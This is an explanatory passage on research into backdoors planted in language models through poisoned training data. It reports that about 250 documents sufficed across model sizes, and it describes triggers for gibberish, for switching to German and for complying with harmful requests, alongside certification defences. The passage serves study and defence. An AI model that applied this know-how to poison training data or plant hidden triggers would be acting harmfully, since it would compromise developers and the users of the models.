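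They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. To measure this, they used *perplexity*, which is high when a text is improbable. They counted the attack as a success if the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

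The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but it didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that needed less compute. They continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

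The experiments don't show whether such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues didn't put the pre-trained models through realistic safety training, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more examples.

### A count or a fraction

Earlier experiments on poisoned pre-training gave the adversary a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the experiment. That is about 600 times more than the 250 documents that were enough.

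The number of poisoned documents required may grow slowly with the size of the dataset. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked, the number could have increased by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and the largest model, while the clean data increased more than twentyfold. If it had grown with the square root of the dataset size, it would have increased more than fourfold. This is consistent with the concentration theorem, because the theorem's square-root budget is only an upper limit on what the best attack needs.

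How the poisoned examples are spread across batches matters as well as their number. The Pythia model had to see more of them to learn the backdoor when many were packed into the same batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned data.

The attack added 250 documents, so a defender who starts from the poisoned corpus would need a certificate that covers 250 deletions, computed for prompts that contain the trigger phrase. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but that doesn't certify robustness to 100 added documents, since a better attack might succeed.

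Whether to measure an adversary's power as a number of documents or as a share of the corpus depends on how they reach the data. Someone who publishes web pages can produce a certain number of them, however large the corpus is, while someone who can edit a major source controls a share. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of a typical pre-training dataset.

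The learning algorithm also determines how the number of bad records a model can tolerate grows with the dataset. With a fixed sample size, Rose and Oprea's certificate depends on the fraction of bad records, so it covers twice as many in a dataset twice as large. In the approximate formula for DP-SGD, the number covered grows with $\sqrt{n}$ if the batch size and the number of passes stay the same. Both methods limit how much a few records can influence the prediction. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, adding clean data gave almost no protection.
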